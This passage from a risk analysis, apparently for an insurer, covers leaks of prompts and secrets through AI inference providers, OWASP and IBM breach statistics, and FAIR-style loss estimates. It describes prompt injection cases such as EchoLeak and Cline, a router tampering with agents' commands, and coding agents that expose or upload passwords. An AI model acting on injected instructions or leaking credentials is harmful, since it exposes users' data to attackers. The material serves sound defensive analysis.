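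The lookup shows which route leaked, but not which company on the route was responsible. To narrow this down, Moore sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers. If prompts sent to a host through reseller A lead to logins, but prompts sent to the same host through reseller B never do, reseller A is the likely source. If both lead to logins, the host is the more likely source. The comparison needs many requests, because a thief may try only some of the stolen keys.

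Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that the team also used error messages and image requests to map about 2,000 routes. Hundreds of these routes included a system the researchers could not identify. A company that buys access through such a route can't ask every operator on it for a contract, because it doesn't know who they all are.

Planted secrets reveal a leak only if someone tries to use them. A thief who copied the claimant's medical report but ignored the AWS key beside it would go undetected, so the experiment probably missed some leaks.

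### Three breached hosts, and readers who needed no breach

Dragos found signs that attackers had broken into at least three hosting providers. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) reports that the earliest breach dated from mid-July and that none of the three providers knew it had been breached until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, which contained a couple of hundred AWS keys. They tried some of the keys within hours and eventually used them in tens of thousands of requests to AWS.

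According to UA.News, the attackers looked for stored files and more passwords, added their own users so they could return, and tried to switch on AI models at the account owner's expense. The host had rejected some of the stolen requests before they reached a model, so Moore inferred that the attackers were copying requests as they entered the host's systems. The hosts handled real customers' prompts alongside the planted ones, so Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied those too. This inference is strong because the attackers had no obvious way to identify the planted prompts in advance.

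Cybernews reports that several sellers on a marketplace for AI computing used standard logging tools to view and keep customers' prompts, without needing to break in. Moore concluded that some intermediaries had passed the data to people who then used the planted credentials.

From July to October, systems belonging to a Chinese AI laboratory visited planted links from more than half of the requests sent to its models. Root.cz's *Výzkumník posílal AI přihlašovací informace a pak kontroloval jejich zneužití* identifies the laboratory as MiniMax. For requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, the share was about two-thirds. The marking plainly didn't stop the visits, but the higher share doesn't mean that it attracted attention, because the marked requests may have taken different routes. Requests sent to American hosts that resold the laboratory's models led to the same visits.

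People in China evidently saw at least one of the links. Cybernews reports that it turned up in a company's internal chat. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes a link that was opened from China 24 days after Dragos sent it, and later from several other devices.

### What the companies replied

On 22 November 2026, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* that it had dropped three hosting providers. It also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (each is one provider's connection for one model), some only as a precaution. OpenRouter said that the findings showed no breach of its own systems and that it had notified all potentially affected customers. It is now adapting Dragos's method for regular checks, and providers must pass a review to regain the label.

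OpenRouter had still not named the three providers by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), and other accounts disagree about who they were. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* names Together AI, Phala and Novita. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, says they were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. ENTER.CO may have taken its names from notices that Together AI, Phala and Novita had published and OpenRouter had linked to.

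Those notices describe three different kinds of leak. ENTER.CO summarises them as follows:

- At Together AI, an AI coding agent exposed a password on GitHub. An outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts that customers had sent to three models in June and July.
- At Phala, an attacker took over a server that handled requests from OpenRouter to a DeepSeek model on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November.
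- Novita had set up its routing wrongly and sent some requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax itself, from 28 May to 11 November.

AtlasCloud, a fourth provider, voluntarily withdrew its models while it tested its security. Dragos sells security products and so benefits from alarming results, but these notices confirm that prompts did leak from several hosts. The insurer might not have received any of the warnings. If it rents its assistant from a software vendor that uses OpenRouter, the vendor is OpenRouter's customer, and the insurer depends on the vendor to pass the warning on.

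### What the experiment can't measure

The couple of hundred keys stolen in the largest breach amount to about one in 10,000 of the planted prompts, but this is not the chance that a given prompt leaks. During the thefts in late October, the attackers took everything Dragos sent to the breached host, while a customer using another host at the time lost nothing to them. A company's risk therefore depends much more on which hosts it uses, and for how long, than on how many prompts it sends.

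Techno-Science points out that the experiment doesn't show that all AI providers leak. The experiment also provides little evidence about the risk of buying directly from a large provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. If Dragos had watched five large providers for all five months and seen no breach, that would equal only about two years of observing one provider. If each provider suffered one breach a year, there would still be about a one in eight chance of seeing none (e⁻²·⁰⁸ ≈ 0.12), even with two million prompts.

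Moore nevertheless recommends going directly to a leading provider if a company can't run the model itself. There are good reasons for this even without a measured rate: fewer companies handle the data, the insurer has one contract to enforce, and a large provider probably has more security staff than a discount reseller. But a breach at a large provider would also expose many more customers at once.

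### Employees who paste secrets

Often the first disclosure happens when an employee enters confidential information into an AI service. In 2023, Samsung engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT, and the company then restricted its staff's use of such tools. Nobody attacked Samsung, and no published evidence shows that the code reached a competitor. The harm was that Samsung no longer controlled the code or knew who had a copy.

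It is hard to establish how often this happens now. The router study provides one of the more direct counts from 2026. The researchers set up badly secured relay services, which strangers soon began to use for real work, and saw 99 leaked credentials in 440 Codex sessions. This is roughly one for every four or five sessions, though a few carelessly run projects could account for many of the leaks. People who send their work through an unknown relay are probably also less careful than the insurer's programmers.

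Other figures come from companies with something to sell. ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* cites a finding by Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, that data loss incidents linked to generative AI more than doubled in early 2025 and made up 14 per cent of all data loss incidents in business software traffic. Such an incident may only mean that a filter recognised something sensitive in a prompt. TechRound reports a finding by BDI that nearly half of sensitive prompts go through personal accounts. The article also quotes the head of product at nexos.ai, which sells software for managing AI use. If BDI's figure is even roughly right, a company that inspects only its approved assistant misses many sensitive prompts.

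Some staff publish their chats by accident. Several chatbots let users share a conversation through a link, and anyone who finds the link can open it. Obsidian Security, which sells protection for online business software, reports that a researcher collected 143,000 such conversations from several providers and found in them an access token for another AI service and AWS key identifiers that looked valid.

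Coding agents can leak secrets without anyone pasting them into a prompt. Programmers often keep passwords in a settings file inside the project folder. If an agent opens that file to understand the project, the passwords enter its context window and the software sends them to the provider. Roleke tested this and concluded that coding agents will upload secrets left within their reach. He sells a gateway that removes such secrets, so he has a commercial interest in the finding, but the mechanism follows from how agents work. At the insurer, the provider could receive the password to the claims database this way without any attacker or any mistake by the model.

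### Web flaws and open folders

AI platforms also have the same weaknesses as other websites. In March 2026, researchers used SQL injection to get into Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI platform. McKinsey said that nobody had accessed client data. It has a strong interest in saying so, but no public evidence contradicts it. Because the intruders were researchers, the case counts as a demonstration and doesn't show what a leak costs.

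Such a platform is still an attractive target, because it collects questions and documents from staff who would never otherwise store them in one place. A break-in at the insurer's assistant could reveal which claims it suspects, how it negotiates and what its lawyers advise. The software that connects a company to its models can be equally valuable. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* points out that one such gateway may hold the keys for every model provider the company uses. (Wiz sells cloud security.)

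Assistants can also reveal files to employees who shouldn't see them, without any break-in. Suppose somebody in the insurer's personnel department shared a salary spreadsheet with "everyone in the company" five years ago, just to send it to one manager. Hardly anyone knew where it was, so the mistake did no harm. Now a handler asks the assistant what team leaders earn, and the search step finds the spreadsheet by its contents. A permission check doesn't prevent this, because the file's settings allow the handler to open it.

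If the search step doesn't check who is asking, the handler can also see files whose own settings are correct. To tell the two faults apart, the insurer can use an ordinary employee's account to ask the assistant for salaries, sick notes and disciplinary letters, then try to open the files it mentions from that account, without using the assistant. Any file that opens has the wrong settings, and the search step is at fault for any that only the assistant can open.

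### What a retention setting promises

Providers make several promises about customer data that are easy to confuse. A provider that promises not to train on prompts may still store them, and one that promises to delete them after 30 days still holds recent prompts that an intruder could steal. The strongest promise is zero data retention, which OpenRouter's *Zero Data Retention* defines as a provider not storing the customer's data "for any period of time".

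Whether a provider stored data mattered in some of the November cases but not in others. The intruder at Together AI downloaded stored samples, which would have been impossible if the company had kept none. At Phala, the attacker controlled a server that was processing live requests, so a promise not to store them would have offered no protection. Moore told Cybernews that a privacy flag "only binds the first hop", meaning the first company that receives the prompt. Novita's error happened further along the chain.

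Even a provider that honours a promise not to retain customers' data may make exceptions. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* states that the company still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report. Anthropic decided in 2026 to keep customers' data for 30 days when they use its most capable models. It considers this necessary for security and expected customers to dislike it, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Both companies face a problem that OpenAI described, in which an attacker may ask about a weakness in a firm's software in one conversation and about remote access in another, and each looks harmless alone. Keeping logs helps a provider catch such attackers, but the logs are also worth stealing. OpenAI is developing a system that would detect these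 patterns without giving up zero retention.

By default, OpenRouter lets customers who sign up by themselves use endpoints that keep data for safety checks, while large business customers can use only endpoints with zero retention. A small firm that never changes this setting therefore has weaker protection. Changing it affects only where new prompts go, and OpenRouter does not delete its activity logs on request.

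A gateway can't always verify the data-retention promises of the services it sends requests to. Tangle's *Zero Data Retention (ZDR)* explains that operators on its network self-report which provider they use. Tangle can't verify these reports, so it excludes those operators when a customer asks for zero retention. This reduces the choice of suppliers, but it is more honest than labelling operators as zero-retention without checking.

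### Which control stops which leak

| Route | Main control | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | An approved assistant that staff want to use; blocks on other services | Use on private phones |
| Routers and resellers | A direct contract, or a fixed list of hosts | A breach at a chosen host |
| Stored prompts | Short or zero retention, including in the company's own logs | Copying of live requests |
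| Passwords in prompts | A secret filter; no passwords in folders that agents can read | Secrets with no recognisable format |
| Over-broad file access | Corrected permissions; a check on each user's rights | Misuse by staff with proper access |
| Flaws in the AI platform | Ordinary security testing and updates | Flaws that testers miss |

A secret filter scans each prompt for known formats before it leaves the company. AWS key identifiers, for example, have a fixed length and typical opening letters, so software can find and remove them reliably. A sentence such as "the claimant is being treated for depression" has no such format. The insurer's most sensitive material is ordinary prose about people, so the filter protects its credentials much better than its customers' information.

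If the insurer ran a model on its own machines, its data would no longer pass through the outside companies. Help Net Security's *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first* (2026) quotes Lee, who runs the security vendor Zentera Systems, warning that this transfers the responsibility to the company's own team. The over-shared spreadsheet and the SQL injection would still be risks, and the insurer would have to find staff who can maintain the system.

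Confidential computing is a compromise between the two. The prompt travels encrypted to a protected machine at the host, where only the software inside can read it. Before sending anything, the customer can check a certificate, signed by the hardware, that shows which software is running. But a flaw in the approved software can still expose the text, and Miller notes that Phala, which suffered one of the November breaches, runs models only in this way. One case isn't enough to conclude that confidential computing is less safe, particularly since Miller puts such hosts' share of OpenRouter's traffic at 0.5 per cent or less, but it does show that a certificate alone isn't enough reason to send a host medical reports.

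The insurer can test its suppliers with planted secrets, as Dragos did. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* recommends treating any use of a planted secret as an incident. Free services supply keys that send an alert when somebody tries them. The technique also works outside prompts. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy servers with planted AWS keys that reveal a thief's network address.

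The insurer should send planted keys often because thefts can be short. If an intruder copies requests for six hours, they have only a one in four chance of getting a key sent once a day at a random time. With one key an hour, they would get about six. The insurer also has to exempt these keys from its own filter for secrets, which would otherwise remove them before they reached the supplier. It should keep the test running even if it finds no sign of theft in the first week, since one router in the earlier study began to tamper with agents' commands only after 50 normal requests.

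## What do incident records and surveys say about how often each happens and what it costs?

No public record counts prompt injection, model extraction and data leakage on the same basis, so a company can't compare how likely each is in a given year. OWASP came closest in August 2026, when it checked its ranking of language-model risks against several thousand incidents. IBM and Verizon, an American telecoms company with a security business, publish yearly reports on all kinds of data breaches. Insurers know what they paid out, but their published figures don't separate AI from other causes.

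### How OWASP combined votes and incidents

Earlier editions of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications relied on practitioners' judgement alone. For the edition that OWASP (2026) published on 3 August, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. According to ReversingLabs, a software security firm, the project built classifiers to sort these records, and 6,639 of them, or 86 per cent, had enough detail to be sorted. Practitioners' votes count for three-quarters of the ranking and incidents for one-quarter. The project's leaders did not want one unusual year of imperfect data to override the votes, but an entry can still move if the incident data differ widely from the votes.

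Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes the changes since the previous edition. These six entries have the most bearing on the scenarios here:

| OWASP entry | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Votes compared with incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten on incidents |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
| Excessive agency (a model with more access or freedom than it needs) | 6 | 3 | Close agreement |
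| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top on incidents |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 | |

The final order depends on how OWASP combined the two sources. If it had taken a weighted average of the ranks, prompt injection would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, if it ranked second in both, would have scored 2 and taken first place. OWASP must therefore have averaged something other than ranks, such as points from the vote.

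Incident data can include records from vulnerability databases, which list flaws in products whether or not anyone has exploited them. EchoLeak has an entry, although Microsoft knew of no customer who had lost data through it. Such records can't all show real harm, although Patel, a cloud security engineer whom ReversingLabs quotes, describes the incident data as showing what has caused it. A successful attack on the insurer's own assistant would probably never get an entry, because nobody else uses that assistant. A flaw normally gets one entry whether it affects ten customers or ten million.

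The OWASP ranking offers almost no evidence of how often model extraction happens. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that the 2025 edition dropped model theft as a separate entry. Model cloning is now only part of the entry on unbounded consumption, which rose to sixth place after OWASP rewrote it around attacks that cost the attacker little and the victim a lot. Its rise therefore doesn't mean that more people are copying models.

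Sensitive information disclosure's second-place ranking has stronger support, since the votes and incidents are consistent. But the entry combines training-data leakage with confidential-information leakage, so the insurer can't tell from the ranking which is more common. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, sensitive information disclosure typically starts when users accidentally enter sensitive data that later appears in other people's conversations.

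The high incident count for misinformation suggests that many risk registers have a gap. OWASP uses the term for false or unsupported answers that are credible enough to influence a decision, whether or not an attacker caused them. Air Canada's chatbot gave such an answer when it misstated the refund rules. An insurer that lists only prompt injection, model extraction and data leakage leaves out this kind of loss.

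### Why are so few prompt injections on record?

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." This explanation is hard to test with the count itself, because OWASP could also have taken a high count as proof of danger.

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports a survey of 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach. Only 40 per cent used access controls on their AI models and data. Roughly one in five of the 602 had an AI system breached, and 92 per cent of those lacked proper controls. If the 40 and 92 per cent figures refer to the same controls, about 4 per cent of the organisations with controls had an AI system breached, compared with 32 per cent of those without. The true effect of controls is probably smaller, since a company that has just had a breach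 is more likely to call its controls inadequate.

The same survey also counts against OWASP's explanation, because if 60 per cent of these companies had no access controls on their AI, strong defences are unlikely to be the main reason for a low count everywhere. Steve Wilson, who founded the Top 10, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are improving at detecting them. If he is right, successful attacks should be getting more common, unless companies limit what a manipulated model can do. Excessive agency ranked high in the incident data, which suggests that many companies have not set such limits.

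Measuring the effect of defences would require logs from companies that receive similar attacks but protect themselves differently. If the better-protected companies blocked many attempts and the others suffered many losses, that would support OWASP's position.

Another possibility is that few people are trying to do serious harm. In the web scan by Khodayari and colleagues, only 13 of 15,387 planted instructions were meant to steal data. Researchers could test this by setting up unprotected assistants as decoys, with their own mailboxes and invented customer files, so that from outside they look like those of real companies. If hardly any harmful instructions reached the decoys, defences could not be the reason for the low count. But decoys would miss attackers who study one company for weeks before sending an email.

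Victims may also fail to notice. EchoLeak sent its data out through Microsoft's own service, and the breached AI hosts in the Dragos study learned of the intrusions from Dragos. Even ordinary breaches take an average of 183 days to identify and another 64 to contain, according to IBM figures in SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). At that pace, many companies attacked in spring 2026 did not yet know it when OWASP published its list. A company could check for missed attacks by searching its stored context windows for instructions from outsiders and comparing them with what the assistant did next. This works only if the company kept those records, which a zero-retention policy would prevent.

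Some victims know about an attack but don't tell the public. Data protection laws require companies to report many leaks of personal data to a regulator, but regulators don't usually publish the technical cause. A false summary that leads to an inflated payment may not involve a leak, so those laws may not require a report. Verizon's analysts blame a "culture of secrecy" for missing details even in the cases they receive. Insurers and the firms that investigate breaches could publish totals from their confidential files without naming clients. If those files held many more injections than the public databases, secrecy would be an important reason for the low public count.

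Finally, OWASP's classifiers may have put some injections under another heading. EchoLeak began with prompt injection and could have ended in sensitive information disclosure. It also used an image that the browser fetched automatically, which OWASP now covers under improper output handling. The Cline compromise could count as a supply chain failure or as excessive agency. A short database entry may list only the stolen data or the tampered package. OWASP could test this explanation most easily, because it already has the records. Two reviewers could reread a random sample and record the first step and the final harm of each incident separately.

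More than one of these explanations may be true, and published evidence doesn't show how much of the gap each accounts for. Defences probably explain some of it for some large AI products, whose developers have reported big improvements. For the many companies without basic controls, a small number of serious attackers and poor detection are more plausible explanations. These should worry the insurer more, because the number of attackers can rise quickly and undetected attacks can still cause losses.

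### What IBM's survey counts as an AI breach

IBM's yearly *Cost of a Data Breach* report is the only source here that gives an average cost for prompt injection. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, gathered the data from 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026, across 17 industries and 16 countries. IBM, which sells products that protect AI systems, paid for the study and analysed the results.

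The report describes AI's role in a breach in several ways that journalists can easily confuse. *Shadow AI* in the table means AI tools that staff use without their company's approval.

| What the figure covers | How common | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| All breaches in the study | 602 organisations | $4.99 million |
| Breaches of AI models or applications | 21%, up from 13% a year earlier | |
| – by prompt injection | | $5.89 million |
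| – by model inversion | | $6.07 million |
| Attacks in which the attacker used AI | One in four malicious breaches | $6.04 million |
| Incidents involving shadow AI | 43%, up from 20% a year earlier | $5.39 million |

Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) explains that the 21 per cent covers any compromise of AI systems, their training data or their infrastructure. A criminal who phones the insurer with a cloned voice belongs in the group of attackers who used AI, even if the insurer has no AI of its own. The most common techniques in that group were deepfake impersonation (45 per cent), AI-enabled malware (19 per cent) and AI-written phishing (19 per cent).

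Every organisation in the study had already had a breach of some kind, so the 21 per cent is not the chance that a company will have an AI breach. Estimating that chance also requires the share of companies that have any breach in a year, which can't be calculated from the survey. If that share were one in ten, a figure invented for illustration, about two companies in a hundred would have an AI breach each year.

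Most of these breaches probably had little to do with how language models work. IBM (2026) traces 27 per cent to compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins and another 27 per cent to badly configured cloud services. If the insurer's assistant uses an open storage folder and an intruder finds claim files there, that may count as a breach of an AI system, even though the insurer could secure the folder without changing its model.

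The average cost of prompt injection must also be based on few cases. About 126 organisations (21 per cent) had an AI breach, and prompt injection was one of several causes. If it caused a tenth of those breaches, the average would cover 13 organisations. Twelve breaches at $3.9 million and one at $30 million would give an average of about $5.9 million, even though twelve of the 13 organisations lost about $2 million less than that.

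IBM defines model inversion as inferring or reconstructing sensitive training data from a model's answers, so it corresponds to training-data leakage. The label is doubtful, though, because a breached company may not know whether a leaked address came from the model's weights, a search step or a stored chat. IBM's $6.07 million figure is therefore weak evidence that criminals are extracting memorised records.

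### Did AI cause the extra cost?

*IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* (Joos, 2026) reports that incidents involving AI cost $5.33 million on average, compared with $4.70 million for those that didn't. The $630,000 difference may not all be due to AI, because companies with AI incidents may differ from the rest in size, country or industry, which also affect cost.

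The gap in average cost between breaches with and without AI could come entirely from where the breaches happened. IBM puts the average American breach at $11.5 million. Suppose breaches elsewhere average $4 million and AI affects neither figure. If 10 per cent of breaches without AI and 18 per cent of breaches with AI were American, the averages would be $4.75 million and $5.35 million, a difference of $600,000. To estimate AI's own effect, IBM would have to compare breaches with and without AI at similar companies in the same country, with similar amounts of stolen data.

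It is also unclear which incidents this comparison covers. If every breach fell into one of the two groups, about 46 per cent must have involved AI for the averages of $5.33 million and $4.70 million to give the overall $4.99 million. That is more than twice the 21 per cent that involved an attack on an AI system, and close to the 43 per cent for shadow AI. So the comparison probably includes many breaches where an employee had used an unapproved tool, whether or not this made the breach more expensive.

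AI may be responsible for some of the extra cost if AI incidents take longer to understand. Investigators of a prompt injection have to find out what the model read, what it did and which summaries to distrust, which takes time. In IBM's data, breaches that lasted more than 200 days cost $5.65 million on average, compared with $4.32 million for shorter ones. IBM researchers quoted by Cybersecurity Dive similarly say that such attacks extend the repair work "beyond technical recovery into trust and governance".

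### What Verizon's breach records add

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) has a much larger sample, covering more than 31,000 security incidents in 145 countries, of which more than 22,000 were confirmed breaches. Almost a hundred organisations supplied cases, including investigators, insurers and police forces. Verizon counts an event as a breach only if an unauthorised party definitely received data. This definition would exclude a successful demonstration like Reprompt, or a prompt injection that changed a payment without disclosing anything.

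The main findings of Verizon's report include no figures for prompt injection, model extraction or training-data leakage. Verizon sorts what attackers do into seven broad categories, such as hacking, malware and error, with more specific types below them. If an email containing injected instructions made an AI assistant send out files, the incident could be counted as hacking, and the headline figures would not show that AI was involved.

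The two reports' figures depend heavily on definitions. If IBM's 21 per cent applied to Verizon's 22,000 breaches, more than 4,600 of them would be attacks on AI systems. Verizon would probably have mentioned so many in its main findings, but it didn't. More likely, Verizon recorded many of them as ordinary cloud or software breaches, or IBM's sample contains unusually many. The reports' periods also overlap only partly. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers November 2024 to October 2025, so it can't include the Cline compromise.

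Verizon has better data on what employees paste into AI tools, drawn from data loss prevention software, which looks for sensitive material leaving a company's devices. In these records, unapproved AI use was the third most common action that insiders took without meaning harm, and its share had risen fourfold in a year. One chart covers 858,440 events in which staff submitted data to AI tools, most often source code. Research and technical documents appeared in 3.2 per cent of policy violations, or roughly 27,000 events if that percentage refers to the same total.

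Part of the increase came from more people using AI. The share of employees who regularly used it on company devices tripled, from 15 to 45 per cent. Two-thirds of users did so through non-company accounts, a slightly smaller share than the year before. The figures therefore show more exposure, but not that each employee had become more careless. They also don't show how many of the uploads reached a competitor or criminal, possibly very few.

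### What insurers paid

Insurance claims are better evidence of cost than interviews because they record payments. The *2026 Breach Impact Study* (Hylender, Langlois and colleagues, 2026), from the team behind Verizon's breach report, used about 70,000 American cyber insurance claims from January 2019 to October 2025. About 38,000 of these included a recorded payment, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon Business study finds median breach costs have nearly doubled since 2019*. The median cost rose from $61,000 in 2019 to $110,000 in 2024.

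IBM's average of $4.99 million is about 45 times as high. Both figures can be right because averages are easy to skew, as the HIPAA Journal's *Verizon Releases Inaugural Breach Impact Study* points out. For example, nine losses of $110,000 and one of $48.9 million have a median of $110,000 and an average of $4.99 million. The studies also measure different things. IBM includes lost business, such as customers who leave, which an insurance policy may not cover. Insurers also normally don't pay the part of a loss below the deductible, so the claims understate what victims lost.

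The cost of a cyber claim also depends on company size. Chubb, a large insurer, reported an average claim of $4.4 million in 2025 for businesses with at least $1 billion in revenue, up from $2.2 million a year earlier, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2026). A few very large claims could explain the increase, so it may not continue. Chubb's figure is still a better comparison for a big insurance company than a median that includes small businesses.

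None of these payments is specific to AI. An insurer that paid for a leak through a chatbot would probably record it as a data breach, and one that paid for a transfer triggered by a hidden instruction might record it as fraud. If insurers also recorded the first step of each attack, their claims could provide information about frequency and cost that the other sources lack.

### The evidence side by side

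The table combines these figures with the cases from earlier sections. An empty cell means no reliable figure is known. All the typical losses are averages from IBM's survey, so they may be far above what most victims lose. Stolen access to a model has its own row because it leaves the victim with a bill but doesn't involve copying the model.

| Scenario | Attempts | Confirmed incidents | Typical loss | Worst documented loss | Quality of evidence |
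|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | About eight web pages in a million contain a planted instruction; no count for emails | Chevrolet dealers' chatbots in 2023; very probably Cline in 2026 | $5.89 million (IBM) | About 4,000 downloads of a tampered Cline package; cost unknown | Good for web pages, poor for losses |
| Model extraction | Over 151 million exchanges in the largest alleged campaign | Partial recovery by researchers; no independently verified copy by a competitor | | | Detailed accusations from providers with an interest in the matter |
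| Stolen access to a model | | Several thefts of API keys | | Nearly $1 million in charges | One security firm's cases |
| Training-data leakage | | Song lyrics in *GEMA v. OpenAI*; no known theft of a company's records | $6.07 million for "model inversion" (IBM) | | Strong experiments, doubtful survey label |
| Confidential-information leakage | 858,440 recorded events of data going to AI tools, mostly without malice (Verizon) | At least three breached AI hosts in 2026; Samsung's source code in 2023 | $5.39 million for shadow AI (Baker Donelson) | Customers' prompts stolen from AI hosts; cost unknown | Good for exposure, poor for losses |

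## How can a company estimate these risks for its own systems?

Public records don't give a company the frequencies it needs, so it has to estimate them itself. It can multiply how often it expects a harmful event to happen by what each one would cost. Some inputs will be guesses, but colleagues can see and dispute each one, and replace it when better information arrives. Many risk registers instead use a coloured grid, which can rank risks in the wrong order.

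### Why a coloured grid can mislead

A grid, or risk matrix, has likelihood along one side and impact along the other, each divided into a few levels. Suppose the insurer uses three levels and gives them points:

| Points | Likelihood (events a year) | Impact (loss per event) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.1 | Under $100,000 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 1 | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 3 | Over 1 | Over $1 million |

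A risk matrix multiplies a likelihood score by an impact score and colours the highest results red. A $10 million loss expected 0.09 times a year might score 1 for likelihood and 3 for impact, giving 3 points. A $110,000 loss expected 0.11 times a year might score 2 for each, giving 4 points, so it ranks higher even though it costs about $12,000 a year on average, compared with $900,000 for the larger loss.

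Cox (2008) analysed such grids mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example less than 10 per cent. Very different risks can also fall in the same cell. On the insurer's grid, a $900,000 loss expected 0.9 times a year gets the same 4 points as the $110,000 loss, though it costs 67 times as much on average. Ranking errors can occur even if likelihood and impact are unrelated, according to Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's proof.

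Cox calls grids "worse than useless" for some sets of risks in which frequent events cause small losses and rare ones cause large losses, because the grids rank those risks less accurately than chance would. For example, a simpler grid might have one dividing line on each axis, at 0.5 events a year and at $500,000. It rates a risk below both lines as low and a risk above one of them as medium. In one such set of risks, each risk's yearly frequency and its loss in millions of dollars add up to 0.75. A $350,000 loss expected 0.4 times a year costs $140,000 a year and gets a low rating, while a $50,000 loss expected 0.7 times a year costs $35,000 a year and gets a medium rating. Every medium risk in this set costs less per year than every low one.

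Frequent AI incidents tend to do less harm than rare ones. For example, staff paste confidential text into chatbots every day, usually without harm, whereas a competitor may never copy an insurer's model but could do serious damage if it did.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists 24 problems and recommends replacing grids with fully quantitative methods, whereas Cox only advises caution. A grid can still help people in a meeting set aside trivial risks quickly, but the insurer shouldn't use one to choose between two serious risks or to decide how much to spend on each.

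### Splitting a risk into frequency and loss

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a widely used quantitative method. *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1*, a standard from the industry consortium The Open Group, defines risk as the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss. Like NIST's guide, it separates the number of attempts from the probability that an attempt causes a loss, and it multiplies the two to get the frequency of losses.

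An analyst can split these parts further or stop where there is usable data. If the insurer receives 100,000 documents a year from outsiders and 0.2 per cent contain hidden instructions, it faces 200 attempts a year. If it has already counted the attempts, it can skip this calculation.

The standard distinguishes six forms of loss: lost productivity, the cost of the response, replacement of assets, fines and judgments, lost competitive advantage, and damage to reputation. For the insurer, a leak of claim files could leave claims handlers idle while the assistant is offline and lead to investigators' fees, compensation and lost customers. Listing the forms helps a company avoid missing a cost or counting it twice.

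FAIR measures the loss to one named party. Harm to the insurer's customers counts only if it costs the insurer money through a claim, a fine or lost business. NIST's guide includes harm to outsiders, so a company that uses FAIR should record that harm separately.

The main objection to the method is that its inputs may not exist. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026), which builds on FAIR, acknowledges that companies may find inputs for a specific scenario difficult to estimate and check against operational data. This is true of AI. But someone who puts a risk in the "medium" row of a grid is also guessing its frequency, and nobody else can see the guess.

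### A worked example

All the inputs below are invented. They describe an insurer whose assistant reads claimants' documents, whose staff use AI tools, and which sells access to a model fine-tuned on its claims decisions.

| Scenario | Events a year | Loss per event | Average loss a year | Chance of at least one event in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | 200 hostile documents × 0.5% followed × 20% reaching sensitive data = 0.2 | $1.5 million | $300,000 | 18% |
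| Secrets pasted into AI tools | 30,000 exposures × 1 in 100,000 becoming harmful = 0.3 | $200,000 | $60,000 | 26% |
| Extraction of the fine-tuned model | 0.02 | $3 million | $60,000 | 2% |

The last column uses the formula 1 − e^−λ, where λ is the number of events a year. For prompt injection, λ is 0.2, so the result is 1 − e^−0.2, or about 0.18. The formula assumes that events happen independently and at a steady rate.

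Together the three scenarios cost $420,000 a year on average, but the total in any one year would rarely be close to that. The chance of a year with no event is e^−0.52, or 59 per cent. Pasted secrets and extraction have the same average annual cost, but the insurer would see a fairly common loss of $200,000 from pasted secrets and a rare loss of $3 million from extraction. The three-level grid would give pasted secrets 4 points and extraction 3, even though their average costs are equal.

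The ranking of the risks depends heavily on the estimate that 1 in 100,000 exposures becomes harmful. If the rate were 1 in 10,000, the insurer would expect three events and $600,000 in losses a year, twice the expected loss from prompt injection. The two expected losses would be equal at 1 in 20,000. No published measurement can settle which rate is right. Dragos's test can't because its theft rate depended on which hosts the attackers had broken into.

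Attackers who breach a host also steal secrets in batches, which the calculation ignores. Suppose a breach happens once in ten years and leads to harmful exposures of three of the insurer's secrets at once. The insurer still averages 0.3 harmful exposures and $60,000 in losses a year, but the chance of a loss in a given year falls from 26 to about 10 per cent, and the loss when a breach happens rises to $600,000.

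### Replacing single numbers with ranges

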